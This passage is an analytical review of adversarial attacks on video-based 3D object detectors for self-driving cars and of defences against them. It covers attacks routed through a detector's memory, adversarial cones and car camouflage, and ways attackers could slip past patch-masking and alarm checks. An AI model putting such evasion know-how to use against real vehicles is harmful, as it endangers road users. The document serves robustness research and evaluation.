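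Even with gradients stopped at the memory, the attack still took some account of history, because the past frames contained the adversarial cone during optimisation. An attacker who optimised with clean past frames, or with none, might do worse. Cui and colleagues didn't test that, so their 0.022 may understate how much ignoring memory completely would weaken the attack.

Leaving the past frames clean during the final test is a bigger mistake when the real threat is an object that stays in view. If a tester stops the gradients at the memory and shows the adversarial cone only in the current image, BEVFormer still detects 49 of the 181 cones with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the gradients pass through the memory and the adversarial cone also appears in the past frames, it detects only 26, so the simpler test nearly doubles the detector's apparent success.

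Sending gradients through the memory makes an attack more elaborate but not always stronger. When the past frames showed an ordinary cone, it made the attack slightly weaker, by 0.010 in confidence, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. The optimisation had relied on past frames that the attacker no longer controlled. Pavlitskaya and colleagues' reused noise had the same weakness to a greater degree, and worked much less well once some of the four frames were clean. To find a detector's weakest performance, a tester has to optimise the perturbation for the past frames that the attacker can produce.

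### Which threat each test represents

| Threat | Current frame | Past frames | Closest experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief digital intrusion | Attacked | Clean, with the real object visible | Xie and colleagues on BEVDet4D; Cui and colleagues with an ordinary cone in the past |
| Intrusion that has just ended | Clean | Attacked | Pavlitskaya and colleagues with only the oldest frame attacked |
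| Long digital intrusion | Attacked | Attacked | Pavlitskaya and colleagues with all four frames attacked; Xie and colleagues on BEVFormer |
| Object that stays in the scene | Attacked | Attacked, from other distances and angles | Cui and colleagues with the adversarial cone in the past |

It is realistic to assume a clean history when an attacker with access to the camera data alters only a frame or two, but not when the attack lasts long enough to reach the stored features. BEVDet4D uses an earlier frame that is about 1.25 seconds old, so that frame would protect it from an attack on every frame for only about that long, after which the earlier map would also come from attacked images. Late slow fusion has no clean frames left by the fourth attacked frame. BEVFormer has no fixed point at which its clean history runs out, but its memory contains corrupted features from the second attacked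 frame onwards.

A brief attack may do little harm even if it makes the detector miss an object. In a driving system, a tracker links detections from one frame to the next and keeps an object for a set number of missed frames before deleting it. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) therefore counts only attacks that last longer than this. The detector's memory could extend a short attack past that limit or make it fail. In the one-number example, suppose the detector misses a car whenever the shift is above 0.2. One attacked frame then causes two misses, at 0.4 and 0.24, where a single-frame detector would miss the car once. If the detector misses the car only when the shift is above 0.5, the same attack causes no misses.

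Tests with an attacked history are a better fit for a printed patch or an adversarial cone, but when a parked car with a patch first comes into view, the memory contains neither the car nor the patch. As the camera approaches, corrupted features accumulate and the attack can become stronger or weaker.

The cone experiments show how large such changes can be. Cui and colleagues optimised their cone for several viewing angles, using three headings: 30° to the left, straight ahead and 30° to the right. At 6.5 metres, BEVFormer's confidence was 0.07 when the cone faced straight ahead, between 0.16 and 0.24 when it was turned by 15° or 30°, and more than 0.5 at 45°. Moving the cone one metre to either side raised the confidence to between 0.13 and 0.18.

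Compared with a cone optimised for one heading, the cone optimised for several lowered BEVFormer's confidence by 0.28 at 45°, but it worked less well from the front and at a distance of 10 metres. An attacker with a fixed object can therefore affect every frame in which the object is visible, but has to compromise between them. An attacker who alters the camera data avoids that compromise by choosing new noise for each frame. Doing this over many frames is the hardest test for a detector with history, and results from a single altered frame or a printed patch can't replace that test.

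## Whether the comparisons between detectors are fair

Multi-frame detectors usually score higher than single-frame ones on clean video. If an attack lowers both scores by the same number of points, the multi-frame detector still scores higher, even though using earlier frames did not protect it. A fair comparison has to separate resistance to attack from ordinary accuracy. It also needs two detectors that differ only in whether they use earlier frames, and few published comparisons use such a pair.

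### A lead that existed before the attack

Let $M$ be the score of a multi-frame detector, $S$ the score of a single-frame one, and $L$ the points each loses to the attack. Then

$$M_{\text{attacked}} - S_{\text{attacked}} = (M_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{clean}}) + (L_S - L_M)$$

When one detector outscores another under attack, only the difference between their losses can count as evidence of protection. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, BEVFormer led DETR3D by 6.7 NDS points with scene-long patches covering 5% of each object, and by 5.8 points at 10%. It already led by 5.7 points on clean images, so its smaller loss contributed only 1.0 point to the first lead and 0.1 points to the second.

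The retained share gives BEVFormer more credit:

| Attack | Points lost, DETR3D / BEVFormer | Share of NDS kept, DETR3D / BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Scene-long patches, 5% | 13.9 / 12.9 | 67% / 73% |
| Scene-long patches, 10% | 19.0 / 18.9 | 55% / 61% |
| Class patches, 5% | 12.7 / 12.0 | 70% / 75% |
| Class patches, 10% | 19.4 / 23.9 | 54% / 50% |
| New patches for each frame, 5% | 25.4 / 32.0 | 40% / 33% |
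| PGD noise, 1/255 | 26.3 / 36.2 | 38% / 24% |

With class patches at 10%, BEVFormer lost more points and kept a smaller share of its clean score. It still scored higher, but only because its clean score was higher to begin with. Against scene-long patches, BEVFormer did better on both measures, though the difference in points lost was tiny at the larger patch size.

However, a detector that leads on clean data can lose that lead under attack. Xie and colleagues found that PETR-VovNet, a single-frame detector, fell from a clean NDS of 45.5% to an average of 15.3% under attack, while DETR3D fell from 42.2% to an average of 17.6%. BEVFormer's steady lead against scene-long patches therefore counts in its favour, but we can't conclude from it that using past frames is the reason.

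In Zhu and colleagues' study, DETR3D and BEVFormer were trained with the same optimiser, number of training passes and image augmentation, but probably not the same image size. The study's BEVFormer has the same clean scores as the version Xie and colleagues call BEVFormer-Small, which takes images of 1280 × 720 pixels, whereas their DETR3D takes 1600 × 900.

Using larger images can raise a detector's score under attack more than adding an earlier frame does. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BEVDet on images twice as wide and twice as high, its NDS under scene-long patches rose from 12.7% to 18.9%. BEVDet4D, which adds an earlier frame, scored 17.5%. The larger images also raised BEVDet's clean score from 37.2% to 41.0%.

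BEVDet and BEVDet4D are more closely matched, but Zhu and colleagues don't give a clean score for BEVDet4D. Xie and colleagues measured 45.7% for a version with the same type of image network. If that figure also applies here, BEVDet4D's lead over BEVDet fell from about 8.5 points on clean images to 4.8 under scene-long patches and 5.9 under class patches. BEVDet4D would still have kept a slightly larger share of its clean score under scene-long patches, 38% against BEVDet's 34%.

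The comparison between BEVFormer and its static version, which uses no history, doesn't establish which resisted the patches better, because the static version's clean score is missing. With scene-long patches at 5%, BEVFormer kept 73% of its clean score, while the static version scored 30.3%. The static version kept a smaller share than BEVFormer if its clean score was above 41.5%, and a larger share if it was below. For class patches, the threshold is 43.9%. Both thresholds are plausible clean scores for such a detector.

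### How much of its score each detector keeps

Xie and colleagues give clean and attacked scores for four pairs. The attacked scores are averages over their noise and patch attacks:

| Detector | Clean NDS (%) | Attacked NDS (%) | Points lost | Share of NDS kept | Share of mAP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | 40.57 | 14.93 | 25.64 | 37% | 28% |
| BEVDepth4D | 48.44 | 21.44 | 27.00 | 44% | 34% |
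| BEVDet | 37.70 | 10.69 | 27.01 | 28% | 21% |
| BEVDet4D | 45.70 | 15.86 | 29.84 | 35% | 24% |
| BEVFormer-Base, no history | 41.28 | 15.85 | 25.43 | 38% | 24% |
| BEVFormer-Base | 51.76 | 14.45 | 37.31 | 28% | 20% |
| BEVFormer-Small, no history | 26.23 | 13.15 | 13.08 | 50% | 43% |
| BEVFormer-Small | 47.86 | 15.93 | 31.93 | 33% | 27% |

Whether history makes a detector more robust depends on the measure. The version with history lost more points under attack in all four pairs, but still scored higher under attack in three of them. With history, BEVDepth and BEVDet kept a larger share of their original scores, while both sizes of BEVFormer kept a smaller share. This difference in retained share matches a difference in the attacks, which left the past frames clean for BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D but altered them for BEVFormer.

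Attacked score and retained share conflict most clearly for BEVFormer-Small. History raised its attacked score by 2.8 points, so a driver would be better off with it. But the model kept only a third of its clean score with history, compared with half without. History lowered the retained share for both Small and Base, but whether it raised or lowered the attacked score depended on the model.

Retained shares are also biased in favor of weak detectors, which find mainly easy objects. Suppose a scene has 40 easy cars and 30 hard ones, and an attack hides half of the easy cars and all the hard ones. A weak detector that finds only the easy cars goes from 40 to 20 and keeps 50%. A strong detector that finds all 70 also ends with 20 but keeps only 29%. The strong detector looks more fragile, although the attack hid the same easy cars from both. This bias could affect BEVFormer-Small's retained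 shares, because its version without history was by far the weakest detector in the table on clean images.

NDS also complicates the comparison at low scores, because a detector can keep a third of its NDS while losing most of the objects. In a separate test with AutoPGD, a stronger form of PGD that adapts its step size, DETR3D had an NDS of 13.7% and an mAP of 5.2%. Under the NDS formula, mAP contributed 2.6 of those 13.7 points, and the size and attribute terms contributed 10.5. Those terms stayed high because the few boxes that still matched real objects were about the right size and often had the right attribute. The mAP column above avoids this problem, and it shows smaller differences for BEVDet and BEVFormer-Base.

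The shares in the table also mix two sets of scenes, because Xie and colleagues measured clean scores on the full nuScenes validation set but attacked scores on nuScenes-mini. If the small set were harder or easier by the same factor for both detectors in a pair, their order would stay the same. The order by NDS would reverse only if the change of scenes affected the two clean scores by factors that differed by about 20% for BEVDepth, 22% for BEVDet, 38% for BEVFormer-Base and 51% for BEVFormer-Small. Differences that large seem unlikely, but measuring clean scores on nuScenes-mini would settle the question with very little work.

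Small differences in attacked scores are harder to trust. DETR3D averaged 17.6% under attack with ordinary training and 19.5% when it was trained on rare classes more often. This change has nothing to do with history, but its 2.0-point gain is larger than the 1.4-point difference between BEVFormer-Base with and without history. Xie and colleagues ran all their experiments with one random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores vary from run to run.

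### Removing history without retraining

Researchers can get a detector without history by training one without past frames or by withholding past frames from a multi-frame detector that has already been trained. The second kind was trained with an input it no longer receives, so a low score may reflect this change from training rather than the value of history.

Xie and colleagues mark the detectors they had to retrain because no public version existed. Neither BEVFormer entry without history has that mark, and they don't explain where those entries came from. The clean scores suggest that at least BEVFormer-Small had its history switched off without retraining. Its mAP fell from 37.0% to 13.2% without history, while BEVDet, a separately trained single-frame detector, scored only 2.3 points below BEVDet4D.

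A comparison across the two studies supports the same conclusion. BEVFormer-Small without history had an NDS of 26.2% on clean images, while Zhu and colleagues' static BEVFormer scored 30.3% with adversarial patches on the objects. If theirs was also the small version, as the matching scores of the full detectors suggest, a properly built detector without history did better under attack than the other did on clean images. For BEVFormer-Base, the drop in clean mAP without history was much smaller, from 41.7% to 34.6%, and we can't tell from the scores alone whether anyone retrained it.

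Comparing a detector with a version handicapped by the removal of its history can make history look either good or bad. Wang and colleagues' small BEVFormer had the same clean mAP as Xie and colleagues' BEVFormer-Small, both with history and without. Under Wang and colleagues' colour attack, the detector kept 72% of its clean mAP with history and 5% without. Under Xie and colleagues' attacks, it kept 27% with history and 43% without. The networks in the two studies appear to be the same, yet history helped under one study's attack and hurt under the other's. Neither result shows how a detector designed for single frames would have behaved.

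Tests with accidental damage to the images show the same split between absolute and relative scores. *RoboBEV* (2023), a benchmark that includes failed cameras and lost frames, compares BEVFormer with and without history to isolate the effect of past frames. History improved BEVFormer's corruption error, which reflects absolute performance, but lowered its resilience rate, a kind of retained share, from 69.33 to 60.40. If the benchmark also used a version with its history switched off, the same doubt about retraining applies.

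An extended study, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), also compares BEVFormer's internal features with and without history. For both versions, it measures how far the features from damaged images lie from the features that the version with history produces from clean images. This favours the version with history, because features produced without history would differ from that reference even if the images were undamaged. A fair comparison needs to measure each version against its own clean features.

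### Whether a longer history adds robustness

Pavlitskaya and colleagues shortened the history instead of removing it, and concluded that a longer history adds robustness. On nuScenes, the scores for cars without an attack fell as the history got shorter, from 73.20% with four frames to 63.12% with three and 52.18% with two.

They give no attacked scores for the shorter networks and don't say which attack they used. Their only other evidence is a statement that the attack strength "also decreases" as the history gets shorter. Read literally, this means the attack does less damage to the shorter networks, which contradicts their conclusion. They may have meant that the scores under attack decrease, which would fit the conclusion.

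Both readings could be true of networks that are equally robust. Under universal noise of 5/255, the four-frame network kept about 12% of its clean score. If the shorter networks had kept exactly the same share, the results would have been:

| Frames used | Clean score (%) | Attacked score if every network kept the same share (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.20 | 9.03 | 64.17 |
| 3 | 63.12 | 7.79 | 55.33 |
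| 2 | 52.18 | 6.44 | 45.74 |

The last two values in each of the two right-hand columns are invented. In them, the score under attack and the number of points lost both fall as the history gets shorter. The conclusion requires the first trend, and the sentence about attack strength implies the second. Neither trend would mean that a longer history had made the network harder to fool.

Clean scores fell by 21 points when the input went from four frames to two, whereas Weber and colleagues found a gain of only about three points over a counterpart with no history at all. They used KITTI and a different spacing between frames, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, such a large drop suggests that something besides the missing frames may have weakened the shorter networks. The blocks that merge the frames each halve the time dimension, which suits four frames but not three, so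 the shorter networks may have needed a different structure. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't describe any change to it.

*RoboBEV* compares versions of a detector that use a short history, a long history, or both, though it tests them with failed cameras rather than attacks. When cameras failed, the short and long versions had nearly identical resilience rates, 65.04 and 65.13. When frames were missing, the combined version's rate was almost 10% higher than either of the other versions' rates. *RoboBEV* concludes that robustness depends on how a detector combines past frames as well as on how many it uses.

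### Whether a detector uses its history at all

A detector may receive twenty frames and still base nearly every prediction on the last one. Comparing it with a single-frame detector would then reveal little about the effect of using earlier frames. In *Temporal Preservation over Processing*, Tomotaki-Dawoud, Hilsmann and colleagues (2026) developed TemporalLens, a set of tests for whether a detector relies on those frames. The tests hide, shuffle, duplicate or degrade chosen frames in a clip and measure how far the detector's mAP falls. They hide a frame by filling it with the dataset's average colour, which disturbs the network less than black would.

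The tests used two networks based on YOLOv8, a fast single-frame detector. One stacks all the frames as extra colour channels of a single image and uses ordinary two-dimensional convolutions. The other, YOLO-3D, uses convolutions that also extend over time, as the later layers of late slow fusion do. One dataset contains 12-frame clips of kidney transplants, in which the networks detect surgical actions and objects. The other contains 20-frame clips of dairy cows, in which they locate 23 points on each animal's body. Both networks must make their predictions for the last frame.

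| mAP (0 to 1) | Surgery, stacked | Surgery, 3D | Cows, stacked | Cows, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full clip | 0.852 | 0.868 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Last frame hidden | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.246 | 0.880 |
| Only the last frame shown | 0.743 | 0.767 | 0.000 | 0.390 |
| All frames but the last shuffled | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.809 | 0.669 |
| Middle 60% of frames at low resolution | 0.867 | 0.850 | 0.943 | 0.372 |

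The two networks are almost equally accurate on full clips. With the last frame hidden, the stacked network fails on both datasets, while the 3D network still locates the cows' joints well from the earlier frames. In the surgery clips, even the 3D network relies mostly on the last frame. It reaches 0.767 with that frame alone, and shuffling the other frames makes almost no difference.

The bottom row shows a drawback of using history. With 12 of the 20 cow frames at low resolution and the last frame intact, the 3D network's score fell from 0.960 to 0.372, while the stacked network's barely changed. Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues argue that a detector that reads across frames is necessarily more exposed when those frames are corrupted. The cow results support this for one kind of damage, but "necessarily" is too strong because the same damage hardly affected the 3D network in the surgery clips.

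Some of the difference between the stacked network and the 3D network may come from the tests. The stacked network scored zero on the cows when it was given only the last frame, yet it hardly needed detail in the middle frames. It may have failed because it wasn't trained on clips full of blank frames, rather than because it lacked the information that blanking removed. The 3D network also has about twice as many weights and needs roughly three times the computation, so the way it handles time isn't the only difference.

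None of these changes is adversarial, so a detector that copes with a blank or blurred frame may still fail when an attacker adds faint noise to that frame. TemporalLens is more useful as a check before comparing detectors under attack. If hiding or shuffling the past frames doesn't affect a multi-frame detector's clean results, a difference under attack probably comes from something other than its use of past frames, such as its training or size.

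### What a decisive comparison would need

Researchers could isolate the effect of history by training two versions of one detector with the same image network, image size, training data and schedule. The version without history should keep the same layers but receive the current features in place of the old ones, during both training and testing. In BEVDet4D, for example, this version would stack the current feature map with a copy of itself. Both versions would then have the same number of weights, and neither would be tested on a kind of input it hadn't been trained on. Training each version several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

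The two versions should also have the same clean accuracy. It is better to match them by mAP than by NDS, which includes velocity error, because a detector can't measure velocity well from a single moment. Stopping the multi-frame version's training early would lower its mAP, but would also leave it less trained than the other version. A safer method is to save both versions at several stages of training, plot attacked mAP against clean mAP, and compare the curves where they overlap. Researchers could also count only the objects that both versions find without an attack, so that neither is scored on harder cars than the other. Clean and attacked scores should come from the same scenes.

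Each version then needs an attack designed for it. For the multi-frame version, the gradients should pass through the history to every frame the attacker controls. Researchers should also run the simpler attack, which stops the gradients at the memory, and use the more damaging result of the two. The simpler attack can occasionally work better, as it did for Cui and colleagues when the past frames were clean. Researchers should also add steps and restarts until the scores stop falling. Xie and colleagues tried AutoPGD on five single-frame detectors, and ten steps cut BEVDet's NDS to 7.7%. Their published results don't include an AutoPGD test of a multi-frame detector.

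The multi-frame version should be tested with the attack in the current frame only, in past frames only, and in both. Each test should be run both with fresh noise for every frame and with one fixed pattern, since BEVFormer's results differed so much between the two. The limit on noise should be the same in each frame. This lets the attacker change more pixels when the detector uses past frames, which is realistic for someone who has broken into the camera system, but it makes the total attack on the multi-frame version larger.

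If the multi-frame version still did better than the single-frame version at equal clean mAP, with its entire history under attack, then using history would make the detector more robust. If it did better only when the past frames were clean, the protection would depend on the attacker being unable to alter them. If it did worse with an attacked history, the past frames would have made the detector easier to fool.

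## Training and checking methods that make multi-frame detectors harder to attack

After training on attacked sequences, the late slow fusion network withstood universal noise almost completely. It did much worse against kinds of attack not used in training, and noise made for one specific sequence could still erase every detection. Other defences use the video itself: they follow a patch from frame to frame, raise an alarm when an attack lasts for several frames, or use the previous BEV map to predict what the current one should contain.

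### Adversarial training on whole sequences

In adversarial training, a detector learns from attacked images that carry the correct labels. Pavlitskaya and colleagues made these attacks during training with five steps of PGD. For each sequence $x$, they added the same perturbation $m$ to all four frames and adjusted it towards $\varnothing$, the label with no objects. They then updated the network's weights $\theta$ towards the correct label $y$:

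$$m_{k+1} = m_k - \text{step}\big(\nabla_m \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+m_k),\,\varnothing)\big), \quad k = 0,\dots,4$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \text{step}\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+m_5),\,y)\big)$$

Each of the attack's five steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, in addition to the two passes that ordinary training needs for each weight update. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report that training took five times longer. They also had to raise the attack's learning rate sharply, because five steps at the usual rate would barely have changed the images.

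Two methods reduce this computation by reusing gradients. "Free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the weights and the pixels in the same backward pass, with reported speed-ups of 7 to 30 times. YOPO reuses the gradients of the early layers and is four to five times faster than PGD training. Both methods require the attack and the training to use the same loss, but here the attack minimizes the loss for the empty label while the training minimizes the loss for the correct one. The shared gradient would only be useful for attacks that raise the loss for the correct label.

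Pavlitskaya and colleagues wanted to stop universal attacks but trained with per-instance perturbations. They relied on an earlier finding that training against per-instance attacks also protects against universal ones.

### What the trained networks withstood

Pavlitskaya and colleagues made new universal patches and noise against each trained network, so the attacks were not left over from the undefended one. The table gives average precision for the one-class networks and mAP for those with two classes:

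| Network, and perturbation used in training | No attack (%) | Patch (%) | Noise, 5/255 (%) | Noise, 10/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, one class, patch | 74.04 | 61.89 | 27.71 | 27.65 |
| nuScenes, one class, noise 5/255 | 72.24 | 3.51 | 71.85 | 68.19 |
| nuScenes, two classes, patch | 28.69 | 17.95 | 7.02 | 0.53 |
| nuScenes, two classes, noise 5/255 | 27.10 | 12.83 | 25.78 | 20.69 |
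| KITTI, one class, patch | 66.47 | 52.18 | 24.46 | 23.07 |
| KITTI, one class, noise 5/255 | 62.77 | 42.82 | 61.52 | 61.75 |
| KITTI, one class, noise 10/255 | 53.24 | 32.15 | 53.24 | 53.07 |
| KITTI, two classes, patch | 50.86 | 44.18 | 23.88 | 14.83 |
| KITTI, two classes, noise 5/255 | 41.95 | 27.90 | 41.95 | 41.35 |
| KITTI, two classes, noise 10/255 | 38.50 | 25.76 | 38.49 | 38.49 |

Each network hardened with PGD withstood the attack it was trained on but often not the other one, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that such a network "is able to withstand the studied attacks". The one-class nuScenes network trained on noise scored 71.85% under noise of 5/255 but 3.51% under a patch, lower than the undefended network's 6.20%. An attacker who could choose either attack would therefore do more damage to the hardened network than to the undefended one.

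Training on patches had a similar side effect on KITTI, where the patch-trained networks scored about ten points less than the undefended ones under noise of 5/255. Despite the 3.51% result in one setting, training on noise raised the score under a patch in the other three. Pavlitskaya and colleagues don't report training any network on both patches and noise, which would be the obvious remedy.

The training that protected the KITTI networks also lowered their accuracy on clean data. The one-class version fell from 74.82% to 62.77% after training on noise of 5/255, and to 53.24% after training on 10/255. Pavlitskaya and colleagues call the loss on clean data slight, which fits nuScenes, where no PGD-trained network lost more than one point. KITTI had only 3,689 training sequences, compared with 52,060 for nuScenes, which may be why the same training reduced accuracy so much more on KITTI.

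Some of the scores under noise look too high. The one-class KITTI network trained on noise of 5/255 scored 61.52% under noise of 5/255 and 61.75% under noise of 10/255. The 10/255 limit allows every pattern that the 5/255 limit does, so an effective search should do at least as much damage with it. The difference is tiny, but it suggests that the search for a universal pattern got stuck. If so, the network is less resistant than these scores indicate.

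### Cheaper training, and noise made for one sequence

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried two less compute-intensive training methods on the two-class nuScenes network. One pasted a random patch into the images half of the time, drawing from a fixed pool made in advance against the undefended network. This took about as long as ordinary training, but when attacked with a new patch, the network scored 9.13%, about half the 17.95% it reached with training that generated fresh patches.

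The other method, R-FGSM, starts from random noise and takes a single gradient step. It did not protect the network, which scored 27.51% without an attack and 0.24% under noise of 5/255, lower than the undefended network's 0.74%. Pavlitskaya and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist perturbations produced in a single step but remains vulnerable to those found over several steps.

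The hardened networks were also attacked with perturbations made for a single sequence over 1,000 steps. Noise of 5/255 removed every detection. A patch was less effective, and the network still found several of the cars. This test used only one example sequence, so it can't give a success rate, but it shows that the training did not remove the weakness to per-instance noise. The network had been trained on such noise, but only on noise made in five steps.

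Pavlitskaya and colleagues point out that universal attacks are much more feasible in real life than per-instance attacks. An attacker can't run 1,000 steps between two frames. But Wei and colleagues' generator was fast enough to make a new perturbation for every video frame, so speed alone doesn't rule out per-instance attacks. None of the studies discussed here tested such a generator against a hardened multi-frame detector.

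The results also do not show whether using earlier frames makes adversarial training more effective, because Pavlitskaya and colleagues did not adversarially train a single-frame detector for comparison. They also perturbed all four frames of each attacked training sequence, so the network could not learn from those sequences how to use a clean frame to correct a corrupted one.

### Training BEVFormer on a camouflaged car

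The closest experiment for BEVFormer is in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which optimised an adversarial paint pattern that covers a whole car. The pattern makes the BEV features around the car resemble those of the same scene without the car. In a driving simulator, it lowered BEVFormer-Base's average precision for the car from 0.618 to 0.191.

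Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors on 500 simulated samples that showed the camouflage. The average precision of BEVFormer-Base on the camouflaged car rose to 0.615, nearly its value with ordinary paint. BEVFormer-Small recovered less, rising from 0.285 to 0.479, compared with 0.721 for ordinary paint.

They report no new camouflage optimised against the fine-tuned detectors, so BEVFormer-Base may have recovered only because it had learned to recognise this one paint job. The reused patches of Pavlitskaya and colleagues show that such learning can give little protection once the attacker makes a new pattern. Part of the gain probably also came from extra training in the simulator. LSS, a network that marks vehicles on a BEV map, scored higher on camouflaged cars after fine-tuning (0.614) than it had on ordinary cars before (0.509).

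Simple processing did not help much. Blurring the camera images raised BEVFormer-Base's score under attack to 0.283 at best. Blurring the BEV features lowered the score, and so did JPEG compression, which reduced it to 0.113 at the strongest setting. The camouflage evidently doesn't depend on fine detail that compression would destroy.

### Finding a patch once and following it

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes Themis, a defence that looks for adversarial patches and covers them up. It relies on the observation that a patch produces a dense cluster of very strong values in the network's first layer, while the strong values of an ordinary image are scattered. In a sample of 12,000 images, about 86% of those with a patch had a single cluster, and about 80% of those without one had more than three.

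The search keeps every value above 75% of the layer's maximum and slides a window over the result. A region becomes a candidate if these values fill more than 85% of the window. Themis then masks each candidate in turn and runs the detector again. If masking one region changes the detector's output and masking the others doesn't, Themis treats that region as the patch.

Running all these checks on every frame made detection 3.3 times slower. Han and colleagues therefore ran them only on key frames, one frame in ten, and used optical flow to carry the result forward. They built two versions:

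- For a detector that processes every frame separately, the flow shows where the patch has moved, and Themis masks that place in the new image.
- For a detector that works like Deep Feature Flow, Themis removes the patch from the key frame and warps the cleaned features to the frames in between.

The test videos showed people walking in T-shirts printed with a patch that hides them from YOLOv2. Without a defence, the detector found the people 4.4% of the time when it processed each frame separately and 4.8% when it carried features forward. With Themis, the rate was above 93.8% in every version. Average mAP rose from 0.03 and 0.05 to between 0.53 and 0.68.

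Both undefended figures come from the same detector and the same videos, so they help show how carrying features forward affects an attack. It made almost no difference against a patch that stayed in view and so appeared in the key frames too.

Reusing information from earlier frames doesn't make Themis more accurate either, but it does save time. Checking every frame gave the best results. Carrying the mask forward lowered mAP by less than 0.03, while carrying features forward lowered average mAP by 0.15 because small errors in the flow shift the boxes. With flow, the defence increased running time by 15% to 29%, depending on the detector.

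Themis can easily follow an attack that is consistent over time, such as a patch that moves with a T-shirt, once the key-frame search finds it. If the search misses the patch, the error lasts until the next key frame, either as an unmasked patch in nine more images or as corrupted features warped into them. An attacker could also try to keep the patch from causing strong values in the first layer. Han and colleagues tested this on still images but not on video. At the strongest setting, Themis still found 82.1% of the patches, and the attack worked only 7.9% of the time.

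The method is less useful when the perturbation covers the whole object. Masking a patch on a T-shirt leaves the person's head, arms and legs in view, but masking an adversarial traffic cone or a fully camouflaged car removes the object the detector should find. Han and colleagues also exclude faint noise over the whole image because they consider it impractical in the physical world.

### Alarms that wait for three frames

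*Weighted Average Precision*, the 2020 paper that ignores attacks too short to defeat a tracker, proposes a method that detects attacks but does not correct their effects. It runs the detector YOLOv3 twice on each frame, once on the original image and once on a copy with slightly fewer colour levels. Small changes to an image often disrupt adversarial noise, so the two sets of detections should differ more when the image has been attacked. The paper measures this difference $D$ from the areas and confidences of the boxes, giving small boxes less weight because they tend to change even in clean images.

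The alarm goes off only if the difference exceeds a threshold $\tau$ in three frames in a row:

$$\text{alarm} = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \mathbb{1}[D_i > \tau]$$

The factor $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The published formula uses a sign function instead, which, taken literally, would also raise the alarm when two of the three frames fell below the threshold, because the two minus signs cancel. The method compares each frame only with its own altered copy, not with the next frame.

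Against C&W, a strong white-box attack, the three-frame rule classified 85.4% of cases correctly, compared with 72.1% for single frames. The size of this gain is doubtful because another table in the same paper lists about 84% for single frames with the same reduction in colours. The abstract gives a larger gain of 17.76 points because it combines the effect of the three-frame rule with that of changing from mAP to the new measure.

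A lasting attack is more likely than a brief one to meet the three-frame condition, but the alarm also requires the detector's results to differ between the two copies of each frame. An object designed to work from many distances and in changing light may well still work after the loss of a few colour levels. The detector would then miss it in both copies, and the alarm would not go off. The camouflage of Lyu and colleagues worked even better after JPEG compression, which suggests that this is a real danger. *Weighted Average Precision* doesn't test an attack designed to evade the check.

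The check could also miss errors carried in a detector's memory. YOLOv3 processes each frame separately, so an attack on earlier frames doesn't affect its result on a clean image. In a detector like BEVFormer, an attack on two frames could leave errors in the memory that spoil detection in the third. If the detector uses that memory for both the third image and its copy, it may produce the same wrong detections for both, and the check would find no difference.

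Comparing detections across frames might catch some attacks that this method misses. BEVFormer often detected one of Cui and colleagues' adversarial cones at 10 metres and lost it at 6.5 metres. A cone that vanishes as the car approaches is suspicious if nothing has moved in front of it. This check would not help if the detector never found the object.

### Predicting the current BEV map

*RESBev*, by contrast, is a defence for detectors that build BEV maps, and its tests include BEVFormer. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, argue that BEVFormer's own use of history is a weak protection because it mixes the old map directly with corrupted features from the new images. Their method first predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's movement, without looking at the new images. It then uses the prediction $f_t^{\text{pred}}$ to select matching information from the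 possibly corrupted current map $f_t^{\text{corrupt}}$:

$$f_t^{\text{rec}} = f_t^{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\text{CrossAttn}\big(f_t^{\text{pred}},\, f_t^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

The network learns the gate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, which controls how much of the new information enters the reconstructed map $f_t^{\text{rec}}$. That map goes to the detection layers and can serve as the starting point for the next prediction. Training always corrupts the current images but corrupts the previous ones only sometimes. The target is the map that the clean current images would produce.

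The table gives NDS for BEVFormer-Base, averaged over three strengths of each attack. BEVDiffuser is a rival method that removes noise from BEV features:

| NDS (%) | No defence | RESBev | BEVDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.8 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| FGSM | 30.1 | 50.2 | 44.3 |
| PGD | 28.2 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| C&W (not used to train RESBev) | 22.8 | 49.9 | 38.2 |

These results would be remarkable if the attacks had targeted the complete system, but Zhuo and colleagues don't say that they computed the perturbations through the added modules, and their results suggest that they didn't. An attack aimed at the defence should normally get stronger when it may change the image more. In a related test, BEVFormer marked vehicles on a map instead of detecting them. As the PGD budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, its score without the defence fell from 26.1% to 11.4%, but its score with the defence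 stayed at 38.9%. For another network, SimpleBEV, the defended score rose with the budget.

The attack on the undefended detector was also weak. It reduced BEVFormer-Base's NDS to 28.2% on average, whereas Zhu and colleagues reduced a smaller BEVFormer's to 11.7% with a budget of only 1/255. One possible cause is that the only PGD loss Zhuo and colleagues describe is for marking vehicles on a map, and this loss may be poorly suited to hiding them from a detector.

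RESBev depends heavily on the previous map, which an attacker who controls several frames can corrupt. In the map-marking test on BEVFormer, the prediction from history alone averaged 35.5% under attacks and image damage, and adding information from the current images raised this only to 38.8%.

Zhuo and colleagues attacked 50 frames in a row and fed each reconstructed map into the next prediction. Under PGD, the score fell only from 31.5% after one step to 30.8% after 50, so errors hardly built up. But the test used LSS, a network with no memory of its own, and the task was again to mark vehicles on a map.

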